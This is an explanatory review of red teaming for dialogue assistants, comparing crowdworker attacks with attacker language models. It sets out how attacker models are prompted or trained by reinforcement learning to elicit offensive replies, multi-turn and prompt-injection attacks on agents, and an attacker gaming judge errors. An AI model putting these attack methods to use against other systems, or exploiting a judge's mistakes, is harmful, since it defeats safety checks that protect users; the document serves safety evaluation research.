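# Red teaming dialogue assistants with language models and with crowdworkers: a comparison

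## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison fair?

A dialogue assistant is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and can therefore continue almost any conversation a user begins. That text includes insults, private details and dangerous instructions, and some of this can resurface in the assistant's replies. Developers adjust the model to make that less likely, but they cannot check every conversation in advance because users can type anything.

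Red teaming is one response to this problem. Developers attack their own assistant to find harmful behaviour before others do. The usual cautionary case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked in 2016 into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft took it down, and Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked the attack that worked.

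Since 2022, the attacks have come mainly from crowdworkers and from a second language model, called the attacker model. Developers hire crowdworkers through online labour platforms, and these workers usually have no specialist training. The attacker model generates attacks in bulk.

### The loop: attack, reply, judgement

Red teaming with language models and with crowdworkers follows the same three-step procedure, which *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out. An attacker writes a message, the target model (the assistant under attack) replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. With crowdworkers, people write the messages and often judge the replies too.

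One mild exchange from the experiments by Perez and colleagues illustrates all the terms. The attacker model asked a chatbot which superpower it would pick, and the chatbot chose invisibility because it would be useful for spying on people. The judge was a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled conversations to tell offensive replies from inoffensive ones. It flagged 46.3% of the replies that mentioned invisibility, though a human reader might not find most of them offensive. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), describes other kinds of judge. Some match replies against a list of keywords, and some are general-purpose language models instructed to grade them.

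The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a reply judged harmful. If 40 of 1,000 questions produce such a reply, the rate is 4% per question. Many studies instead measure the share of goals achieved. A goal, such as getting the chatbot to endorse spying, counts as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly for the same chatbot.

The superpower question is a single-turn attack, which ends after one message and one reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker would continue, perhaps by asking whom the chatbot wants to spy on, and would use the earlier replies to steer the later ones. Some harms appear only in multi-turn attacks. When Perez and colleagues had an attacker model and a chatbot converse for up to eight turns each, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on.

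Attacks also differ in whether they adapt to the target's replies. If a crowdworker asks one chatbot the superpower question and a researcher sends the same words to a newer assistant two years later, the researcher is using a static attack, meaning a prompt replayed unchanged from an earlier occasion. An adaptive attacker would read the newer assistant's reply, notice that invisibility was a promising topic, and base the next question on it. An attacker can also adapt without a long conversation, by revising one opening question over hundreds of separate single-turn attempts.

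### From classifiers to chatbots

Crowdworkers did red teaming before language models did, and their first target was a classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a detector of offensive language would label safe, then retrained the detector on those messages and repeated the process. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020, revised 2021) had crowdworkers attack chatbots instead and collected 5,784 conversations. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University replaced the human attackers with a language model. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released the largest collection of human attacks from this period, containing 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers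 on models built by the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that they planned to compare manual and automated red teaming systematically in future work.

### Five conditions for a fair comparison

A success rate from the human collections and one from an attacker model do not by themselves show which attacker is better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about who is attacking, and how the testers sampled. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. To test whether people or language models attack better, a researcher must therefore hold the rest constant, which in practice means giving both the same target, judge, number of turns, and chance to adapt, and stating the budget.

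The same target means the same model, settings and goals. Crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues chose their own topics. If people mostly try to elicit insults while an attacker model generates requests for medical misinformation, the difference in their success rates reflects the choice of topic as much as any skill. Even a shared list of goals needs checking. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids.

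The choice of judge can change both the measured success rate and which model appears more vulnerable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight commonly used judges the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models from Meta had produced under one method of attack. Measured success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, and another rated the newer one more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The first gap may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The second remained significant, but it arose largely because the judge mistakenly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human annotator, working from written criteria, saw little difference between the models. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed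 their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

Using one judge throughout does not settle the matter either, because a judge can make more mistakes on one attacker's material than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let *α* be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The success rate a study should expect to report is then

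TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

In their example, half of the attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. The same can happen when comparing two sources of attack. For example, some automated methods produce near-gibberish, which may provoke rambling replies that a judge wrongly labels as compliance.

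A fair comparison has to count turns and attempts together, since each is another chance to succeed. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two replies at every turn and asked for the more harmful one, which they said doubled the opportunities to get a harmful reply. Automated methods can multiply the opportunities much further. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one automated method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%. The first result came from drawing 392 replies per goal and counting the goal as met if the best of them was harmful, while the second came from drawing one reply per goal. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a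 setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. A person typing each message by hand cannot compete on that measure, so a per-goal comparison that ignores the number of tries will favour automated methods almost regardless of what either attacker writes.

Comparisons that use human attacks often deny the attacker a chance to adapt, more easily than they break any other condition of fairness, because human attacks are expensive to collect and researchers naturally reuse them. When a prompt is replayed, the attacker can no longer read the reply and try something else, which is what made the human attacker dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues encountered this problem with one of their safeguards, a prompt containing fourteen examples of good conduct. It had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with static prompts, but made no discernible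 difference when crowdworkers attacked in live conversation. They suggest, without having tested it, that the static prompts were less adversarial.

Work on prompt injection, where an attacker tries to divert a model from its user's task by hiding an instruction in material the model reads, gives a clearer idea of the size of the loss. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average against one small model, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The gap may be larger or smaller for chat assistants, but there is little reason to expect none. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive attacks as a baseline that can overstate security, because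 a well-resourced attacker who knows the defence will work around it.

The budget is the hardest condition to define. *Render Before Reading* (2026) is unusual in stating one. Its human evaluation used seven red teamers with experience of attacking models, for 144 hours, at a cost of about US$20,000. Even when budgets are stated, they are hard to equate, as an appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains. Software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person before its first success, and may still finish sooner. Human skill also varies so much, particularly in open competitions, that the average entrant's results are a poor guide to a good entrant's. Equal numbers of attempts will tend to favour people, and equal hours will tend to favour software, so a careful study would report attempts, hours and money.

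It also matters whether attackers choose their own method. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses records from Crucible, a set of hacking challenges against AI systems, and finds that automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is one user on one challenge. Everyone faced the same challenges, which is not true of most comparisons. But users chose their own approach, and the 3–5% who automated anything may well have been stronger attackers to begin with.

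Few studies meet all five conditions. The original comparison by Perez and colleagues meets more than most but falls short on two. They put 2,598 machine-written questions from each of their methods, and 2,598 opening questions by crowdworkers from the collection of Xu and colleagues, to the same chatbot, with one judge and one turn each. But the crowdworkers had written their questions for other, much smaller chatbots, while the strongest attacker model had been trained against this one, with a reward for every offensive reply. The two sides also had no common budget. The judge was trained on the same human collection, so its errors may not have fallen evenly on both sides. The experiment does show that an attacker model trained against a chatbot can match questions that people wrote earlier for other chatbots. It doesn't show how crowdworkers would have done if they had been talking to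 the same chatbot.

### Measuring a model and training it

Developers use attacks to measure how often a model fails or whether it is safer than its predecessor, and to train a model to fail less. Some red teaming does neither and only looks for examples of failures that nobody had thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism because it yields no rate to compare. Ganguli and colleagues used one collection for both measurement and training. They aimed 17,739 of their 38,961 attacks at a single model, and used the workers' choices between paired replies to train a scoring model that later made other assistants safer. They used the remaining attacks to compare models of different sizes and designs. Xu and colleagues likewise trained on most of their conversations and held some back as a fixed test.

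Measurement and training require different kinds of prompts. A set of prompts for measurement should represent a defined range of attacks and be large enough to measure how often the harm in question occurs. Kaur calculates how much evidence it provides when a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, which is hardly evidence at all. The prompts must also separate safe models from unsafe ones, and an attack that succeeds equally often against both doesn't help a developer distinguish them. That same attack is valuable for training, because it exposes a weakness that developers need to fix in every model.

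Selection can also make a comparison misleading when the test messages were chosen because they fooled one of the classifiers being compared. Dinan and colleagues (2019) repaired their classifier three times, each time by training it on messages that had fooled earlier versions. In the third round, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the twice-repaired version. The twice-repaired version therefore scored 0 on that round's test set, on a scale where 100 means finding every offensive message with no false alarms. The once-repaired version, which the workers had not been trying to fool in that round, scored 32.1. But on the first-round messages the twice-repaired version did better, scoring 79.0 against 71.8, so the third-round scores don't show that the second repair made the classifier worse. The third-round messages were still useful for training, and the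 version trained on them scored 59.9 on the third-round test set.

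## How does a language model write attacks?

Perez and colleagues took their attacker, target and judge from Gopher, a family of language models that DeepMind had trained on internet text. The target was a chatbot made by giving the largest Gopher model a hand-written introduction, which presented the text that followed as a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI assistant. This model has 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The attacker was the same model with a different introduction. The judge was a Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive.

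Attacking a model with a copy of itself gives developers an advantage over outsiders, who usually cannot obtain a copy. Perez and colleagues expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find. In one of their tests, the attacker model generated a question about a particular person or organisation whose email address the target had memorised.

The attacker model only needs to send questions and get scores back, without access to the internals of the target or the judge, so the same procedure works on any chatbot and with any automatic judge. The researchers also wanted questions in ordinary language. Earlier search methods altered characters or words until an attack succeeded, and often produced gibberish that no user would type.

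### Four ways of generating questions

The simplest method is zero-shot generation, in which the attacker model sees no examples. Its prompt is the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and the model continues the list. Perez and colleagues drew each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, but only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability, which keeps the text fluent but varied. They cut each result after its first question mark, discarded any without one, and repeated the process until they had half a million different questions.

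The researchers did not mention offence in that one-line prompt. The questions it produced are mostly small talk about work, family, romance and hobbies, yet 18,444 of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers could also test for other harms by rewriting the prompt, for example to request questions about someone's phone number. Finding a suitable prompt typically took a few minutes of trial and error.

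Stochastic few-shot generation reuses those results. The researchers put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as the first items on the list, and the attacker model wrote the sixth. They drew the five at random, but favoured questions that had worked. The probability of drawing a question was proportional to

exp(*r* / *T*),

where *r* is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the reply to that question was offensive. *T* is called the temperature and controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Perez and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose the pool held only three questions, whose replies had scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

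| Judge's score *r* | Weight at *T* = 0.1 | Chance of being drawn first | Weight at *T* = 1 | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 98.2% | 2.46 | 47.2% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1.8% | 1.65 | 31.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 1.11 | 21.2% |

The low temperature matters more in a realistic pool, where failed questions far outnumber successful ones. If 37 questions in 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the 37 account for about 99% of first draws at a temperature of 0.1, but only 8% at a temperature of 1. Each prompt contains a different random set of five questions, so the new questions do not all imitate the same examples.

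Perez and colleagues tried several temperatures with a smaller attacker model of 7 billion parameters. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 more than doubled the share of offensive replies, with almost no loss of variety in wording. The attacks also became cruder, with the share of questions that were themselves offensive rising from 6.8% to 36.1%.

Supervised learning changes the attacker model's parameters, whereas few-shot generation changes only the prompt. The researchers trained the model on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions to make it more likely to produce similar ones, and used the other 10% to check its progress. They went through the data only once, because further passes would have pushed the model towards memorising particular questions.

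In reinforcement learning, the attacker model learns from new attempts instead of old successes. It writes a question, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and the training procedure adjusts the attacker model to make high-scoring questions more probable. Perez and colleagues started from the model they had already trained by supervised learning. They set the reward at

−log(1 − *r*),

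and gave a fixed penalty of −3 to any output without a question mark. With natural logarithms, a reply that the judge scores at 0.5 earns 0.69, one at 0.9 earns 2.30, and one at 0.99 earns 4.61. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9. The formula pushes the attacker model hard towards replies that the judge flags with near certainty.

Left alone, this kind of training tends to settle on one question that reliably pays. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drift, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training then minimises

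*α* × (drift penalty) + (1 − *α*) × (loss from the reward),

where the loss falls as the expected reward rises. A smaller *α* gives the attacker model more freedom to chase the reward. Perez and colleagues tried 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The success rate per question climbed from 14% to 42% across those settings, but at 0.3 the attacker model had largely converged on one pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

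That pattern also shows a weakness in the reward, which depends entirely on the judge's score. A question that exploits a mistake by the judge is rewarded as highly as one that exposes a real harm. The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the replies about invisibility.

Few-shot prompts and supervised training also need examples of successful attacks. If none of the half a million questions had drawn an offensive reply, there would have been no examples to use. Perez and colleagues would count such a result as evidence of low risk, but only for the kind of question tested.

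### From single questions to conversations

Perez and colleagues ran attacks over several turns by having the attacker model and the chatbot alternate messages. The attacker model received the whole conversation so far before writing each new message. About a quarter of the conversations ended before the limit of eight messages a side because the attacker model produced a blank line, which marks the end of a dialogue.

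The researchers generated 4,000 dialogues with each of four methods. In the zero-shot method, the prompt described a user who was subtly trying to provoke the chatbot. A variant used the same prompt but took its opening message from the earlier list of zero-shot questions. The few-shot method added two sample conversations by crowdworkers, drawn from 85 in which a chatbot had given at least seven offensive replies. The fourth method produced ordinary conversations for comparison. In these, the attacker model used the chatbot's own introduction and was not told to provoke anyone.

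Offensive replies tended to become more frequent over the conversation with all three adversarial methods. In one example, the user was angry with someone and the chatbot offered to help write an email. Over the next few turns, it agreed to add swearing, then to add hurtful remarks, and then to make the recipient feel stupid. The attacker model did not always need to be rude to get offensive replies. In another dialogue, the judge flagged most of the chatbot's messages as offensive and none of the attacker model's.

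Perez and colleagues also looked at conversations in which every reply so far had been offensive. The more of these replies there had been, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. They concluded that developers should end such conversations as early as possible.

This pattern has at least two possible explanations. A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, so offensive text earlier in the conversation makes later replies more likely to be offensive. A run of offensive replies may also occur because the attacker model has found a topic that provokes them and stayed on it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but ending the conversation would help in either case.

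### The crowdwork behind the judge

Perez and colleagues say their approach does not rely on manually written test cases, which is true of the zero-shot questions and the methods built on them. However, the judge was trained to recognize offensive replies using human labels from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, Xu and colleagues' collection of attacks on chatbots, so crowdwork still determined which replies earned a reward.

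The judge also learned from that dataset to treat a message's position in the conversation as evidence that it was offensive. When the researchers used the judge to score both the attacker model's questions and the chatbot's replies, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. They traced this to the human conversations, in which the crowdworker always spoke first. Every odd-numbered message therefore came from someone trying to cause trouble, and those messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the even-numbered ones. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered position, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

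They could find this error because they were scoring questions and replies side by side. A bias that affects all replies on a certain topic would be harder to notice, and reinforcement learning would steer the attacker model towards it. The attacker model also gets no reward for eliciting harms outside the judge's labels. For example, a judge trained to recognise hate speech will not detect misinformation.

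Some harms can be detected without labelled examples. Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies for phone numbers and email addresses using software that matches patterns of characters. They looked for text copied from the training data by searching for runs of 13 matching words. Red teaming with a language model depends most on crowdwork for harms that someone has to recognise by reading, such as insults.

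### Attackers that revise

The 2022 attacker model wrote its single-turn questions without seeing how the target had replied to earlier ones. It improved only when the researchers changed its prompt or parameters. Many later methods give the attacker model a record of previous attempts.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses four methods of this family: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. The attacker model begins with a description of its task and one harmful goal. After each attempt, software adds the message, the target's reply and a judge's feedback to the attacker's prompt, and the attacker tries again. Crescendo attacks over several turns of conversation, while the other three use single-turn messages.

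Panfilov and colleagues tested whether better feedback produces better attacks by running PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changing the judge that supplied the feedback. The share of goals achieved within 25 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that a better judge did not lead the attacker models to write better attacks. The share achieved by the one attempt that the judge ranked highest did rise with the judge's ability, because a better judge picked out the best attack more reliably. The reinforcement learning of 2022 differs because it used the judge's scores to train the attacker model.

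The two approaches can also work together. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack a browser agent, an assistant that opens web pages and acts on them for its user. Before committing to an attack, the attacker model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises the draft and repeats the process several times.

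OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, can take many steps, and success may be clear only at the end. The company also gives its attacker model the agent's reasoning, which it does not disclose to outside users. This helps developers find weaknesses early, but it makes the attacker model's success rate a poor estimate of how often an outsider would succeed. OpenAI writes that the attacker model found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign, but gives no counts for either.

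Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first generate a varied list of goals and then generate attacks for them, mainly to avoid the repetition seen in 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* gives an example in which one model generates kinds of illicit advice, such as how to steal a car, and a second model is rewarded for getting the target to provide them.

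### Planning several turns ahead

An attacker model that writes one message at a time may have no plan for the conversation. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) uses this simpler approach. It gives the attacker model instructions, a category of harm and the conversation so far, and asks for a next message that stays within the category. *X-Teaming* (2025) adds explicit planning by dividing the work among four components. A planner drafts several different turn-by-turn plans for a conversation, an attacker writes the messages, a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrites messages that have failed.

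In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a small network to do the planning instead of writing it into prompts. They attach this planner to the attacker model, which they leave unchanged. Before each message, the planner takes a numerical summary of the conversation from the attacker model and produces 64 numbers. A fixed conversion turns these into two artificial words, which the software places in front of the conversation to influence what the attacker model writes next.

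In training, the planner first learns to leave the attacker model's behaviour unchanged, which provides a stable starting point. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the planner, using a judge's score to reward conversations that end in a harmful answer. If reinforcement learning can change every parameter of a language model, the text may eventually stop resembling human language. Perez and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with a penalty for drift, and Li and colleagues addressed it by confining the changes to two artificial words per message.

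Li and colleagues tested the planner with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as attacker and 159 harmful requests as goals. Against another copy of the same model, the attacker achieved 5.0% of its goals without the trained planner and 28.9% with it. Against an older Llama 2 model, which the planner had not trained against, the figures were 3.1% and 18.9%. PAIR, using the same attacker model, achieved 10.1% against the Llama 3 target. For Llama 2, Li and colleagues took PAIR's figure of 6.9% from an earlier benchmark paper.

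The planner had practised on the same 159 requests used in the test, so these figures do not show how well it would handle new goals. Another technique in the same benchmark paper did better against Llama 2, with a success rate of 32.1%. It searches for effective strings of characters, whether or not they read as normal language. The planner's messages look like ordinary conversation, however, so filters that search for strange text may miss them.

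### Training attacker and defender together

Perez and colleagues proposed, as future work, training the attacker and target models together. If the target stays fixed, the attacker can specialise in that model's particular faults, which developers repair only after the attacker's training has finished. In joint training, the target learns from each successful attack, so the attacker has to look for other faults.

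Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a simple request and rewrites it. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker earns a reward if the answer is harmful; otherwise, the defender earns one.

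If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of these. A further reward encourages the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request, which discourages it from turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Because the two roles share one set of parameters but have opposing aims, the training procedure scales the rewards separately for each role, a step Liu and colleagues found critical.

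They also give a mathematical argument for the approach. Let *r* be an automatic judge's score for a reply, between −1 and 1, where 0 or more counts as safe. The attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average *r*(attack, reply).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be below 0. If any attack gave the defender a score below that average, the attacker would switch to it, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So the defender must score at least 0 against every attack, which means its replies are safe.

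The argument applies to an ideal end point, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge actual training is unlikely to reach exactly. Their training also uses extra rewards that the simple game leaves out. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so the guarantee does not cover harms the judge fails to detect.

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender converged on a few themes, while joint training produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. Other methods use separate models for the attacker and the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes AdvGame, which trains the two models against each other. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) train one attacker against many defenders at once so that it does not adapt to the quirks of a single one.

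Joint training gives a developer new attacks, but the attacker's success rate is hard to interpret. If the rate falls during training, the defender may have become safer or the attacker may have become worse. The developer has to test the defender against attacks from other sources to tell which.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The size of the attacker model mattered little in the original experiment by Perez and colleagues. Zero-shot questions from the 7-billion-parameter attacker drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the 280-billion-parameter one. The target was easy to provoke, often with small talk, because only a written prompt restrained it. The attacker's ability matters a good deal against later assistants, which have had extensive safety training.

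Panfilov and colleagues measured this by pairing 22 attacker models with 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs in total. They gave each pair 50 harmful goals from a standard benchmark, with up to 25 attempts at each goal. For each pair, they used the result from whichever of the four methods did best. They removed the attackers' safety training beforehand, because models with such training often refuse to take part. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects.

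An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its examination score. Against most targets, success declined gradually as the target's score approached the attacker's, then fell rapidly once the target scored higher. Success therefore depended more on the gap between the two models' scores than on the attacker's score alone.

To describe the gap, Panfilov and colleagues converted each examination score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. Their median curve across targets is

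log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red teamer scores 89.8%. By this formula, an attacker with that score would achieve about 64% of its goals against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They therefore forecast that people will become less effective attackers as models improve.

The evidence for the forecast about people is much weaker than the evidence for the finding about models. No person attacked anything in the study, which used a score on a multiple-choice exam as a proxy for human skill at red teaming. The best attacker model scored only about 62%, so the study also did not test any attacker at the assumed human level. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people reuse tricks from one goal on the next, which the four methods do not capture. They also note that automated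 methods do not find some of the strategies people have discovered, although these strategies work on many models once known.

General ability is an imperfect predictor of success for models too. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains this, and that it also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in the social sciences than with their scores in science and engineering. Skill at persuasion might explain this, but the correlations do not establish it.

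Special training could also make a model a much better attacker than its examination score suggests. When Panfilov and colleagues wrote, attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones, but Wallace and colleagues have since reported an attacker that works against models it was not trained against. General ability still seems to matter among frontier models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several attacker models against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its authors believe that models that are better at prompt injection are also better at other areas of cybersecurity.

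A developer can keep the gap between attacker and assistant from widening by building each new attacker from its newest model, as OpenAI does. The attacker then benefits from the same improvements in reasoning and planning as the assistant it attacks. Crowdworkers have no equivalent upgrade, though they can learn from experience and share what works.

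## How were the human attack collections made?

Two published collections contain messages crowdworkers wrote when researchers paid them to attack chatbots. Xu and colleagues gathered the first at Facebook AI Research and described it in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues gathered the second at Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. In both, workers talked to a live chatbot and could react to its replies. What they wrote depended on the chatbot, the instructions and how they were paid.

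### Provoking small chatbots

Xu and colleagues asked workers to converse naturally with a chatbot while trying to provoke unsafe replies. The worker spoke first, and each side sent seven messages. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe and, for unsafe ones, guessed how much of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under 50%, or at least half. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, describes a second step in which three other annotators checked the labels. The researchers used only the safe and unsafe labels in their experiments and left the finer grades for others to use.

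The 5,784 conversations contain 78,874 messages, and the annotators judged about 40% of them offensive. Workers wrote roughly two-thirds of the offensive messages and the chatbots the rest. In 79% of the conversations, the chatbot gave at least one offensive reply.

To find out how workers provoked the chatbots, Xu and colleagues had other crowdworkers sort the messages into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity, and other offensive remarks. Hate speech and the other offensive remarks were more common than personal attacks and profanity, perhaps because a person can express both without using an obviously offensive word. Workers also provoked the chatbots with inoffensive questions that invited an offensive answer.

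Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of safe ones. One likely reason is that these chatbots often copied what the user had just written. However, the figures combine all the chatbots, and workers may have sent offensive messages more often to the ones most prone to offensive replies.

The targets were ten chatbots with between 345 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The largest was about a hundredth the size of the chatbot that Perez and colleagues attacked in 2022. Most were versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, with different safeguards. The unprotected BlenderBot gave offensive replies 29.4% of the time. With a classifier screening the conversation, the figure fell to 9.9%. A chatbot that the researchers had set to a hostile style gave offensive replies 89.5% of the time.

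Xu and colleagues advise against using these rates to rank the chatbots, because the workers' skill and experience changed during collection. For ranking, they built a fixed test from 180 of the conversations, 30 from each of six chatbots. Each model continued the same conversations, and people judged its replies. The fixed test removes differences between workers, but its attacks can't adapt to the replies of the model being tested.

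### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues also let their workers choose what to talk about. The researchers asked workers to make an assistant behave badly and gave them a short list of example topics. They also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. The researchers asked for about four turns, and most conversations had between one and four.

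At every turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies. Suppose a worker asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One reply suggests complaining to the landlord, and the other suggests playing loud music at dawn. The worker picks the second, even if neither seems very harmful. The choice records which reply is more harmful, but not whether the attack succeeded.

At the end of each conversation, workers rated the success of their own attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most ratings were at the ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective, so each worker's choices and ratings reflect their own standard. Reviewers who later read some of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

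Google gave its workers much more guidance when it collected conversations for its dialogue model LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (2022), participants received definitions of unsafe replies that covered risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. Some sessions asked for ordinary conversation, some for sensitive topics, and some for deliberate provocation. Three crowdworkers then judged each reply against the definitions, so attackers did not make the final judgment of whether their attacks had worked. Detailed definitions make labels easier to interpret, but they may discourage attackers from looking for harms the researchers had not thought of.

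Google's attackers were also a different group. The surveys covered 106 volunteers, many of them employees, and only 20 crowdworkers, counting repeat participants. Google told participants it would not release the conversations, so outside researchers cannot use them as they use the other two collections.

### Twelve targets

Anthropic's workers attacked assistants of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

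- The plain version saw one example conversation, which was enough to make it behave like an assistant.
- The prompted version saw fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct.
- The rejection-sampling version generated 16 replies from the prompted model, scored them automatically for harmlessness and showed the worker the best two.
- The human-feedback version started from the prompted model, which the researchers then trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that earned high scores.

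The last two versions depend on the scoring model that Ganguli and colleagues trained on the workers' choices between paired replies. This preference model gives each reply a harmlessness score, which is higher for less harmful replies. The 17,739 attacks that supplied its training data all went to the 52-billion-parameter prompted model:

| Model size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Human feedback |
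|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

About 70% of the attacks targeted a plain or prompted model, and workers found these two versions about equally easy to attack. Most of the prompts are therefore attempts to provoke a weakly protected assistant, so they are an easier test for later models than readers might expect from the size of the collection.

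### Did larger models become harder to attack?

Ganguli and colleagues mainly found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no clear trend with size. They scored every reply with the preference model, took the lowest score in each conversation as a measure of the assistant's worst behavior, and compared the averages of these scores across model sizes.

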